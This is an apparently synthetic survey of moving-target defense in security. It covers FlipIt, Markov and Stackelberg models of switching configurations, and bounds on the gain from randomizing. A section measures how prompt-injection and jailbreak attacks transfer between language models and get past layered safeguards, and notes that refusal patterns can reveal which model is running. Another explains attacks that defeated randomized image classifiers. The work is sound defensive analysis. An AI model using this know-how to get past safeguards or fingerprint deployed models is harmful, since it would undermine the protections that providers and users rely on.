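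In the periodic version, each player moves at regular intervals, with a random starting time that the other doesn't know. Suppose a day of control is worth 1 to the attacker, a takeover costs him 3, and the defender resets the password every *t* days at a cost of 1. A takeover at a random moment lasts *t*/2 days on average before the next reset. If *t* is less than 6, each takeover earns him less on average than it costs, so he does better to give up. The defender can therefore keep him out at a cost of slightly more than 1/6 per day.

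This works only while the attacker can't predict the resets. If he learns the schedule, he can move just after each reset and keep control for all *t* days. The defender then has to reset at least every three days to deter him, which doubles her costs. She could instead randomize the gaps between resets. If the gaps are exponentially distributed, knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help him predict the next one.

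Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the lessons of FlipIt to resetting passwords, replacing cryptographic keys and refreshing virtual machines. Jones, Outkin and colleagues, in *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, extended FlipIt to include the time an attack takes and what the attacker learns. They proved that the defender still has a strategy that makes a rational attacker give up. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the periodic version.

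These results apply to attackers who weigh costs against benefits. They also require that each takeover cost the attacker something, which may not be true once he has a reliable exploit.

### Security capacity

In *Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense Games*, Maleki, Valizadeh and colleagues (2016) measure how well a defense resists an attacker who keeps trying. They model the contest as a Markov chain, a process that moves randomly between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. One state is a win for the attacker.

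Let π be the long-run share of time the process spends in the winning state. If the game starts in the worst state for the attacker, his chance of winning at least once in *T* steps is at most *T*π. Maleki and colleagues define the *security capacity* as *c* = −log₂ π. With a capacity of 10, for example, the attacker's chance of winning within 2⁵ = 32 steps is at most 2⁻⁵, or about 3%.

The paper applies this to a computer that hides among *N* network addresses. At each step, the defender moves the computer to a random address with probability λ, or the attacker probes an address with probability μ. The capacity is about log₂(λ*N*/μ). With 1,024 addresses and λ equal to μ, the capacity is about 10, and it falls by 1 each time the defender's rate is halved.

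Frequent moves do less to prevent discovery than this formula suggests. If the computer never moved, an attacker who tried the addresses one by one would find it after about 512 probes on average. Moving it after every probe would only double that number. Moving helps mainly because an attacker who has found the computer loses it when it moves, just as a password reset in FlipIt ends a takeover.

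Making the attacker find several targets at once helps much more. If he needs the current locations of three targets among the same 1,024 addresses, the capacity rises from 10 to at least 25, and his chance of success within 1,024 steps is less than 1 in 38,000.

Layers of defense have a similar effect. Maleki and colleagues simulated three identical layers, where the attacker can work on a layer only while he controls the previous one. He needed 24.3 steps on average to beat a single layer and 14,257 to beat all three, which is close to 24.3 cubed. Their proof guarantees much less, because it covers an easier version of the game in which the defender often has to pause. The attacker won that version in 471.8 steps on average.

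These layers change independently, and old locations are worthless to the attacker. A flaw shared by all the layers would remove much of the benefit. Security capacity also leaves out the cost of moving, so it can't determine the best switching rate.

### An attacker who knows the last configuration

*A Stackelberg Game and Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) includes switching costs by using a *Markov decision process*, a Markov chain in which a decision-maker chooses an action in each state. The action and the state together determine the immediate cost and the probabilities of the next state. The decision-maker aims to keep long-run costs low, and in this model a cost one turn later counts for only a fraction γ as much.

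Here the state is the current configuration, and the defender's action is a probability distribution over the next one. The attacker knows the current configuration and this distribution, but not which configuration will be drawn. He can break any configuration but can attack only one per turn, so he attacks the most likely one. If the attack succeeds, the defender loses 1.

Suppose she can stay where she is for free or move to any of *K* other configurations at a cost of *c* each. If she stays with probability *p*, and staying is at least as likely as any particular move, her expected cost for the turn is

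*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

If *c* is more than 1, the defender should never move. If *c* is less than 1, she wants *p* to be as small as possible, so she gives all *K* + 1 options the same probability. Her cost per turn is then (1 + *Kc*)/(1 + *K*). When *c* = 0.2, this is 0.4 with three alternatives and 0.28 with nine, compared with 1 if she never moves. It can't fall below 0.2 however many alternatives she has.

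When the moves have different costs, the defender adds options one at a time, starting with the cheapest. Suppose staying is free and the other configurations cost 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to reach, with equal future costs:

| Options used, with equal probabilities | Loss from attacks | Average switching cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Stay, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Stay, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
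| Stay, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

She should use the first three. Feng and colleagues proved that the best strategy always gives each option probability 0 or 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options in use. If she made the higher-cost moves less likely, the attacker would concentrate on the lower-cost ones. In some of their simulations, a rule that did this performed worse than choosing uniformly.

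In general, the defender also has to consider how each move affects her later costs. A standard method for this, *value iteration*, starts with a guess of the long-run cost from each configuration. It then repeatedly replaces each guess with the lowest possible sum of the immediate cost and γ times the average guess for the next configuration. In the example with a cost of 0.4 per turn, if γ is 0.5 and the first guess is 0, the next guesses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and they approach the true long-run cost of 0.8.

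Additional configurations help the defender only if she can switch to them directly. When *c* = 0.2, she loses 0.47 per turn with eight configurations that each connect to two others, but 0.40 with four that all connect to one another.

Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker starts with a working exploit for every configuration. Switching still helps because he gets only one attempt per turn and can't see which configuration is running. It would stop helping if he could see the current configuration, as in patrol games, or quickly try all his exploits.

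### Switching costs for a website

Sengupta and colleagues, whose model of a website with four software stacks introduced moving-target defense above, asked the system's administrators to rate each switch from 0 to 10:

| | PHP, MySQL | Python, MySQL | PHP, PostgreSQL | Python, PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, MySQL | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Python, MySQL | 2 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| PHP, PostgreSQL | 6 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
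| Python, PostgreSQL | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Changing the language mostly means sending visitors to another server, but changing the database means converting and copying data. The defender chooses probabilities *x*ᵢ for the four stacks to maximize

expected reward − *w* Σᵢ Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ,

where *K*ᵢⱼ is the cost of switching from stack *i* to stack *j* and *w* is the importance of switching costs. The attackers are an amateur, a database specialist and a general hacker, with probabilities of 15%, 35% and 50%. They choose from 287 different flaws recorded between January 2013 and August 2016.

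The best mixture splits the time evenly between the two PostgreSQL stacks and never uses MySQL. Its expected reward is −3.25, compared with −5 for using all four stacks equally. The move between the PostgreSQL stacks also has one of the lowest switching costs, so the same mixture remains best for every *w* from 0 to 1.

When Sengupta and colleagues raised the cost of that switch to 10, their solver changed to the uniform mixture once *w* reached 0.4. This seems to be an error caused by how the solver approximates the products *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. With exact products, the PostgreSQL mixture scores −3.25 − 5*w* and the uniform mixture scores −5 − 5.25*w*, which is lower for every *w*.

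The formula also assumes that the defender draws each configuration independently of the current one. Feng and colleagues object that this excludes useful strategies. Suppose she uses each of two stacks half the time. If she draws a stack at random every day, she switches every second day on average. If she instead keeps the current stack with probability 0.9, she still uses each stack half the time but switches only one day in ten. This cuts the switching cost by four fifths, but an attacker who knows yesterday's stack can guess today's correctly 90% of the time.

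### Choosing the next configuration and the waiting time together

In *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020), the defender chooses both where to move and how long to stay there. The model is a *semi-Markov* decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary.

| Part of the model | Meaning |
|---|---|
| State *i* | The configuration in the last period |
| Action | The probability *p*ᵢⱼ of each next configuration *j*, and the length τ of the next period |
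| Cost of a period | The expected loss from break-ins plus the expected cost of moving |
| Aim | The lowest average cost per unit of time |

The attacker knows the defender's strategy and the last configuration. If his attack needs time ξ, he controls the system for τ − ξ, or not at all if ξ is longer than the period. For attacker type *l*, let π*ˡ* be its probability and *C*ⱼˡ the defender's loss per unit of time when its best attack succeeds on configuration *j*. With *m*ᵢⱼ as the cost of moving, the cost of a period is

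*c* = Σₗ Σⱼ π*ˡ* *p*ᵢⱼ E[max(0, τ − ξ)] *C*ⱼˡ + Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ*m*ᵢⱼ,

where E means the average over possible attack times, which can differ between attacks and configurations.

Periods of different lengths are awkward for value iteration, so Li and colleagues convert the problem into one with equal steps. They divide each cost by τ and make the system less likely to move in any one step when τ is long. The probability of moving from *i* to a different configuration *j* becomes *q*ᵢⱼ = γ*p*ᵢⱼ/τ, where γ is now a constant smaller than the shortest allowed period. The remaining probability, *q*ᵢᵢ, is the chance of staying. Each round then updates the value *V* of every configuration:

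new *V*(*i*) = min { *c*/τ + κ Σⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ *V*(*j*) }.

The factor κ starts at one half and rises toward 1. The algorithm finds the minimum by trying every period from 0.1 to 2.6 in steps of 0.1, computing the best probabilities for each with a mixed-integer program similar to DOBSS. It stops when the values of all configurations are changing by nearly the same amount. Li and colleagues proved that the resulting strategy is close to optimal.

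They tested it in simulation on the same four stacks, flaws and attacker types that Sengupta and colleagues used. The switching costs were also nearly the same, with a higher cost for switching between the two PostgreSQL stacks. Each period also had a cost of 2 for an update that removes the attacker, even if the configuration stayed the same. Attack times were exponentially distributed, with shorter averages for flaws that the vulnerability database rates as easier to exploit.

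The new strategy cost the defender less than both the uniform mixture and the mixture of Sengupta and colleagues, especially when switching costs were high. It moved between the PostgreSQL stacks when switching costs were low, then settled on one of them as the weight on those costs rose. The two older strategies improved a lot when they could also choose the best period, so much of the benefit comes from timing alone. The comparison may exaggerate the new strategy's remaining advantage, because the mixture of Sengupta and colleagues came from the solver with the inaccurate approximation.

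When the weight on switching costs was above 0.3, all three strategies set the period to the longest allowed, 2.6, so the best period might be longer still. An attack on the easiest flaws takes 0.1 on average, so the attacker would control the system for 96% of such a period. Switching this rarely reduces the defender's switching costs but hardly protects the system against those flaws.

In the model, the defender can also remove the attacker with an update, and the attacker must then start again even if the same flawed software keeps running. An attacker who kept his exploit would return much sooner, so staying on one stack looks safer in the model than it probably is.

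### Learning the costs from experience

Li and colleagues assume the defender knows all the payoffs and switching costs in advance. A defender who doesn't know them can use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its strategy according to the results. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) applies this method to the same website.

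Their program keeps an estimate *Q* of the long-run reward for each combination of current stack, next stack and attack. After every simulated attack, it updates the estimate with

new *Q* = (1 − η)*Q* + η(*r* + γ*V*),

where *r* is the reward it has just received, including the switching cost, *V* is the estimated value of the new stack, γ again reduces the weight of future rewards and η controls the speed of learning. It keeps a similar estimate for each attacker type. It then treats the estimates for the current stack as a small Stackelberg game and solves it to find the new mixture.

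In simulation, this method did better than the uniform mixture from every starting stack. From two of them, it also beat the earlier mixture, which ignores the current stack. One alternative learned from rewards without accounting for the attacker's adaptation. From one stack, it kept switching to whichever option had recently done well, and the attacker kept changing attacks to match. Even uniform random choice did better there, because it gave the attacker no pattern to exploit.

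Sengupta and Kambhampati train the defender against a simulated attacker because reinforcement learning needs far more attacks than a real website could withstand. The learning algorithm isn't given the payoffs in advance, but someone still has to build them into the simulator. If real attackers' goals differ from the simulated ones, the learned strategy may fail.

*QFlip* (2019) applies reinforcement learning to FlipIt to learn when to move against an opponent whose timing is unknown. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) uses learning to find a Nash equilibrium in a game where the players see only part of the situation. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds a cost for changing the defender's policy during learning. Larger changes cost more, whereas earlier work mostly counted how often the policy changed. This cost suits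 an organization that must retrain staff or rewrite procedures, but it differs from the cost of switching configurations under a fixed policy.

### Moving only some of the parts

A defender can also save money by leaving most of a system in place. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Optimal Multi-Target Defense Strategies in Programmable Networking* (Kassem, Rifà-Pous and Garcia-Alfaro, 2026) considers resources, such as databases, that can move between the nodes of a network. The attacker chooses the node that holds the most resources on average.

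A defender with five resources and three nodes could have each resource spend a third of its time at each node. Kassem and colleagues instead leave one resource permanently at the third node. Of the other four, two spend 5/6 of their time at the first node and two spend 5/6 of their time at the second, and all four spend the remaining 1/6 at the third. Each node still holds 5/3 resources on average, but the movement cost in their formula falls by a factor of 20.

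In simulations with ten nodes, their full method reduced total costs by about 10% compared with one earlier method and about 20% compared with another. They estimated the cost of a move from typical server downtime and configuration times, not from a network using the defense. The savings also depend on the attacker caring only about how many resources a node holds. An attacker who wanted a particular database would find it at its home node five times out of six.

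### Tests on running systems

Feng, Li and Kassem and their colleagues tested their strategies only in simulations. Sengupta and colleagues built a working website, with software that translates it between Python and PHP and between the two databases. This shows that the configurations are feasible, but the rewards of −3.25 and −5 come from scores in the vulnerability database, and nobody attacked the site to test which mixture worked better.

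According to Sandia Lab News, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, tested a moving-target defense on two devices that communicated over a 1553 network, a type used in military aircraft. The team worked with Bharat Bhargava's group at Purdue University to find out how quickly machine learning could break the defense. The defender can change the randomization pattern before the machine-learning program learns it. The time the program needs takes the place of the attacker's break-in time in the opening calculation, so the pattern has to change more often if the program is faster.

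## How shared weaknesses limit the gain from randomizing

Switching configurations would not stop an attack that works on all of them, even if switching had no overhead. The gain from randomizing therefore depends on how much the configurations' weaknesses overlap, and a defender can calculate this gain if she knows how often each attack works on each configuration.

### The success table and its two bounds

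In this table, each entry is the probability that an attack succeeds on a configuration:

| | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attack B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Attack C | 0.3 | 0.3 |

As before, the attacker knows the mixture but not the draw, so he picks the attack with the highest average success rate, and the defender's best choice is the minimax strategy. If she uses configuration 1 with probability *x*, attack A succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8*x* and attack B with probability 0.6 − 0.4*x*. The minimax strategy makes these equal by setting *x* to 5/12, and both attacks then succeed 43% of the time. Attack C succeeds only 30% of the time, so the attacker ignores it.

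In general, let *p*ᵢⱼ be the success probability of attack *i* on configuration *j*, and *x*ⱼ the probability that the defender uses configuration *j*. The *value* of the game is the success rate of the best attack against the best mixture:

*V* = min over all mixtures of maxᵢ Σⱼ *x*ⱼ*p*ᵢⱼ.

Two bounds on the value need no optimization:

minⱼ maxᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ ≥ *V* ≥ maxᵢ minⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ.

The upper bound holds because the defender can always use a single configuration, so her best mixture can't do worse than the best single configuration. Here that is configuration 2, where the attacker succeeds at most 60% of the time.

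The lower bound holds because the attacker can always use a single attack. That attack's success rate against a mixture is a weighted average of the entries in its row, so it is never below the smallest of them. Attack C works 30% of the time on both configurations, so no mixture can reduce the value below 0.3.

Mixing helps only if the bounds differ. They are equal when the best attack on the strongest configuration works at least as well on all the others. The defender then can't do better than always using the strongest configuration.

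### Adding a universal attack

Suppose there are *n* configurations, each with its own attack that always breaks it and never works on the others. A defender who uses only one configuration loses every time. If she uses all *n* equally often, each attack succeeds 1/*n* of the time. Any other mixture uses some configuration more than 1/*n* of the time, so the attacker would target that one.

Now add a universal attack that works with probability *u* on every configuration. It succeeds with probability *u* whatever the mixture, while the even mixture still limits the other attacks to 1/*n*. The value is therefore the larger of 1/*n* and *u*. With *u* = 0.2:

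| Configurations | Best specialized attack | Universal attack | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Adding configurations beyond five does not help the defender. Halving *u* to 0.1 while keeping five configurations does not help either, because the specialized attacks still succeed 20% of the time. To do better, the defender would have to both add configurations and lower *u*.

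Overlap can also limit the gain when no attack is equally good everywhere. If each attack always breaks its own configuration and works on each of the others with probability *s*, the even mixture gives a value of

*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*.

With *s* = 0.3, the value falls from 1 to 0.65 with two configurations, 0.44 with five and 0.37 with ten. It never falls below 0.3.

### Differential immunity

Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, proposed a single number for how little a set of configurations overlaps. They were studying randomized image classifiers, where the attacks are adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a neural network misreads them. For each attack, with success rates in percent, they calculate

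(highest rate − lowest rate + 1) / (highest rate + 1).

The *differential immunity* of the set is the smallest of these ratios. It is close to 1 if every attack that works well on one network fails on another, and close to 0 if some attack works about equally well on all of them.

They trained three networks of different designs to read handwritten digits and made an attack for each:

| Attack made for | Success on convolutional network | Success on multilayer perceptron | Success on recurrent network | Ratio |
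|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88.4% | 63.6% | 64.3% | 0.29 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 52.5% | 98.0% | 75.9% | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network | 25.4% | 61.9% | 90.4% | 0.72 |

The differential immunity is 0.29. The two bounds put the value between 63.6% and 88.4%, and the best mixture gives about 71%. Without overlap, three networks would have cut the success rate to about a third. For six networks that classify photographs, the bounds are 47.7% and 77.8%, and the best mixture gives 58%. (The paper reports a differential immunity of 0.34 for this set, but the success rates it lists imply 0.40.) The gain leveled off as Sengupta and colleagues added networks.

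Differential immunity can be misleading because a weak attack lowers it as much as a strong one. In the example with five configurations and a universal attack that works 20% of the time, differential immunity is only 0.05, even though mixing cuts the attacker's success from 100% to 20%. A defender who has the whole table should calculate the game's value instead.

### Shared flaws in operating systems

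Software defenders rarely have such a table, but they can count known flaws that affect more than one system. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, did this for 11 operating systems, using 2,270 flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database recorded from 1994 to 2011. The last column of the table leaves out flaws in optional applications and flaws that an attacker can't exploit over a network:

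| Pair of systems | Flaws in each | Shared flaws | Shared flaws on a stripped-down server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000, Windows 2003 | 495, 560 | 265 | 85 |
| Debian, Red Hat | 213, 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD, FreeBSD | 153, 279 | 57 | 33 |
| OpenBSD, Windows 2003 | 153, 560 | 2 | 2 |
| Debian, Windows 2008 | 213, 334 | 0 | 0 |

Systems share many flaws with others in the same family because they reuse code, but few with systems from other families. On stripped-down servers, 18 of the 55 pairs of systems had no flaws in common.

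However, the attacker needs only one good attack, so a low count of shared flaws does not guarantee protection. One flaw affected six of the systems: OpenBSD, NetBSD, FreeBSD and three versions of Windows. It was in their handling of TCP, a basic internet protocol they all have to support. It let an attacker disrupt a system but not take it over, and rotating among those six would have been useless against such an attack.

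The counts are also imprecise. Garcia and colleagues assume that one exploit works on every system with a shared flaw, which exaggerates the overlap if each system needs its own exploit. The database also sometimes seems to omit affected systems, which would understate the overlap.

Carter, Okhravi and Riordan (2014), in *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity*, estimated overlap from the systems' code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between any two of four Linux systems was 0.59 to 0.87, while FreeBSD's similarity to each of them was less than 0.04. In each of 500 simulated trials, one randomly chosen system was vulnerable, and every other system's chance of being vulnerable equaled its similarity to that one. The attacker won by controlling the running system for three periods in a row.

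The attacker won 79% of trials when the defender chose each new system at random, but only 2% when she always moved to the system least like the previous two. This second rule soon settles into a fixed, and therefore predictable, rotation of three systems. Her advantage came mostly from FreeBSD, which is always one of the three and rarely shares the others' flaws, rather than from unpredictability.

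The result depends on the attacker needing to stay in control. The running system was vulnerable 49% of the time under the second rule and 54% under random choice, so an attacker who needed only a moment would do about as well against either. When Carter and colleagues used real exploits on the same five systems, adding systems even helped attackers with short-term goals, because they needed only one vulnerable system.

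### How often attacks carry over between language models

Researchers measure how much language models' weaknesses overlap by taking attacks that succeeded on one model and trying them on others. Much of the recent data concerns prompt injections, which hide instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. They differ from jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, but both get a model to do what its training should prevent.

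Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected such attacks in a public competition. In about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on 15 models, and the success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B.

Attacks transferred much more often from robust models to weaker ones than the reverse. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern. On average, another model also failed 82.5% of the tasks in which an injection hijacked GPT-5, compared with 39.1% of those in which one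 hijacked DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same asymmetry in an earlier competition with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and adds that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

This is close to the case where the two bounds are equal. An attacker who picked at random from the 44 attacks on Opus would succeed at least 44% of the time on any other model in the study, and the attacks worked about half the time or more when replayed on Opus. In scenarios where he has such an attack, mixing these models can't reduce his success rate much below 44%. Adding a weaker model to Opus would mostly give him an easier target. However, 44 attacks is a small sample, and participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

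Newer data point the other way. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) took attacks that people had written to make a payment agent send money where its rules did not allow, and replayed them on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of 2,809 attacks, only 73 defeated any model, and the most widely effective one defeated five of the 14. But because 97% of the attacks failed on every model, the low transfer may only show that most of them were weak.

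None of these rates directly estimates *u*. Most participants were trying to beat one model at a time, whereas an attacker who knows the mixture would look for an attack that works on every model in it. The best universal attack could therefore be considerably stronger than the replayed attacks.

### Why the weaknesses overlap

A software exploit usually depends on particular code, but many jailbreaks depend on the meaning of a text, which every useful model has to understand. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The survey *SoK* (2026) attributes the shared vulnerability to tendencies that language models have whatever their design: to cooperate and to continue a text in the way it has begun.

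The most detailed test comes from Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 10,329 jailbreak inputs on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, collected ten responses to each, and had another model score how harmful and useful the responses were. They compared two models' internal representations by checking whether the same harmless prompts were close together in both. They examined all 380 pairs of source and target models.

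The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also had high transfer, but no very similar pair had low transfer. Angell and colleagues also took three pairs of models and trained one model in each to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions. This increased both the models' similarity and the transfer of jailbreaks between them, which is evidence that similarity is a cause of transfer.

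If so, the variants that a provider can produce most cheaply, by adjusting one underlying model, may be the least useful to mix. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) supports this with an experiment on 150 small models. Its authors repeated the initial training on the same data with different random seeds, then repeated the safety training with different seeds. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of a shared set of prompts:

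| What changed | Pairs in which the best of 91 attack templates stayed the best |
|---|---|
| Only the safety-training seed | 67% |
| The initial-training seed | 27% |

Two models with the same initial training had nearly identical weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates on individual prompts. Repeating only the safety training therefore adds little variety. Repeating the initial training, which is the most expensive part of building a model, adds more. The gain from randomizing may still be smaller than the 27% suggests, because a template that is no longer the best can still work well. The models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

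The same differences make it easier to recognize which model was drawn. Refusal patterns on 50 random prompts were enough to identify which of 75 initial training runs a model came from in 98% of cases. An attacker who can send that many prompts before the configuration changes may learn which model he is facing.

### Overlap between safeguards

A provider can also keep one model and vary the safeguards around it, but this helps little if the same attacks get past most of them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards. One family of attacks succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected model, and five of the seven safeguards made no clear difference. A guard model, a separate language model that screens requests, cut the success rate to 3%. If a provider used the guard model for half of all conversations and one of those five safeguards for the rest, these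 attacks would succeed nearly 40% of the time.

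## Randomized neural networks against adversarial examples

In 2017 and 2018, several research groups added randomness to image classifiers and reported high accuracy under attack. Three of these defenses lost all of that accuracy when other researchers used attacks that accounted for the randomness. Later theory explains why they failed and when a mixture of networks can still help.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

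Adversarial examples, the slightly altered images from the previous section, can look unchanged to a person. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph that a network correctly labels a king penguin, but labels a chihuahua after noise too faint to notice is added. Researchers usually limit the size of the change. A common limit is 8/255 (about 0.031), which means no color value in any pixel may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

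*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after the worst change within the limit. If the defender draws network *j* with probability *q*ⱼ for each prediction, her robust accuracy on one image is

min over allowed changes of Σⱼ *q*ⱼ*r*ⱼ,

where *r*ⱼ is 1 if network *j* classifies the changed image correctly and 0 if it does not. The minimum comes before the sum because the attacker knows the mixture but has to choose his change before the draw.

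*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that researchers usually cannot calculate this minimum exactly for a large network. Instead, they run the best attack they have and count the images the network still classifies correctly. A weak attack therefore makes a defense look better than it is.

### Two early defenses

Xie and colleagues kept a single network and randomized its input. Their defense enlarges each image from 299 pixels square to a random size of up to 330, then places it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels square. An image can reach the network in 12,528 different versions. On ordinary images the defense cost at most 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. The table shows how one network, Inception-v3, did against a strong attack that improves the image in many small steps:

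| What the attacker prepared for | Accuracy with random resizing and padding |
|---|---|
| The network without randomization | 96.9% |
| One fixed version of each image | 97.4% |
| 21 fixed versions of each image | 62.9% |

Without the defense, the first of these attacks reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Xie and colleagues also combined the defense with *adversarial training*, which teaches a network the correct labels of adversarial examples. The combination placed second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition, while adversarial training alone placed 56th. But the competition ran the same 156 attacks against every entry, so it did not test attacks tailored to this defense. The last row of the table was already a warning about such attacks, since the defense lost a third of its accuracy when the attacker prepared for 21 versions instead of one. Xie and colleagues thought preparing for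 all 12,528 was computationally impossible.

MTDeep, the system in which Sengupta and colleagues introduced differential immunity, draws a network at random for each image. The game treats honest users as a second type of player. If nobody attacks, the defender always uses the most accurate network. If every image is adversarial, she draws the convolutional digit network 27% of the time, the multilayer perceptron 6% and the recurrent network 67%. Attacks succeed 71% of the time against this mix, compared with 76% if the three networks are equally likely.

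Equal weights did even worse after Sengupta and colleagues adversarially trained the digit networks and added a stronger attack. Based on their table of success rates, the attacker fools the convolutional network at most 20% of the time, an equal mixture 23% and the best mixture 16%. The paper gives 24% for its own mixture, but that seems to be the figure for equal weights. The rates for the stronger attack come from only 20 images.

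Both defenses are now outdated. MTDeep's weakness is that it considers only attacks that each target one network. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that when a defender picks from three to six known networks, an attacker may be able to build one image that misleads them all. If so, the mixture's true robust accuracy is lower than the value computed from the game, because the linear program accounts only for the attacks in its table. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses stronger attacks and defenses in the same kind of table, but its solution has the same limitation.

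### Attacking the average over draws

An attacker who has a copy of a network can calculate its *gradient*, which is how much a tiny change to each pixel would affect the network's error. He changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the error fastest, recalculates the gradient and repeats, keeping the total change within a set limit.

Randomness interferes with this because the gradient for one draw can be wrong for the next. An image that he has perfected against one draw often relies on details that another draw destroys. The remedy is to raise the average error over all draws, a method called expectation over transformation:

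1. Sample several draws from the defender's distribution.
2. Calculate the gradient for each of them.
3. Move the image slightly in the direction of the average gradient.
4. Sample new draws and repeat.

This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attacker does not have to guess which draw he will face. He looks for a best response to the mixture, as the follower does in a Stackelberg game. The early tests had used attackers who prepared for something other than the mixture.

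Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tried this on three randomized defenses from a leading machine-learning conference:

| What the defense randomizes | How its developers had tested it | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| The size and position of the image | Attacks on 21 fixed versions, which left Inception-v3 with at least 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
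| Which neurons the network switches off | One step along the gradient of a single draw | 0% |
| Which pixels or patches it replaces | Attacks without useful gradients, which left over 60% accuracy | 0% |

An attack on random resizing counted as successful only if the network gave the attacker's chosen label in all ten random draws, and the attacks still succeeded on every image. Averaging ten draws at each step was enough against the second defense. The attack on the third defense also had to approximate gradients for processing steps that have none.

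The 12,528 versions gave little protection because they all pass through the same network and look much alike. An image that fools a modest sample of them usually fools the rest, so in the terms of the previous section, these configurations overlapped almost completely. The earlier attack used the same 21 versions at every step and, according to Athalye and colleagues, overfitted to them.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses. Seven depended on hiding useful gradients from the attacker, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training, which uses no randomness when it classifies an image, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Sharad and Karame (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, likewise found that randomness could stop attackers with limited knowledge of the system,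 but not attackers who knew the network's parameters and the defense.

### How to test a randomized defense

Based on this experience, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to test defenses against an attacker who knows the distribution of random draws but not the current draw. They accept a fresh draw as a legitimate secret because the defender can replace it at once and the attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. A random vector that the defender picks once and adds to every output would not qualify, since an attacker could work it out by comparing observed outputs with expected ones.

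They recommend first fixing the randomness at a single value and checking that the attack succeeds. If it fails even then, the attack is faulty, and its failure doesn't show that the defense works. The tester can then restore the randomness gradually and measure how far the success rate falls. At each step, the attack should average over several draws. A huge number of possible draws doesn't show that the defense is safe either, because an attacker may need to sample only a few.

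In 2019, the best attacks that used only a model's outputs, and not its gradients, did poorly against randomized models. A randomized defense that resisted them might therefore still fall to an attack that averages over the model's randomness.

### One image and two networks

Attacking the average does not make every mixture useless. Suppose the defender draws one of two networks, A and B, with equal probability, and consider a single image that both classify correctly when nobody has altered it:

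| Which changes fool the networks | Attack success against A | Attack success against B | Attack success against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change fools A and a different one fools B | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The same change fools both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only B can be fooled | 0% | 100% | 50% |

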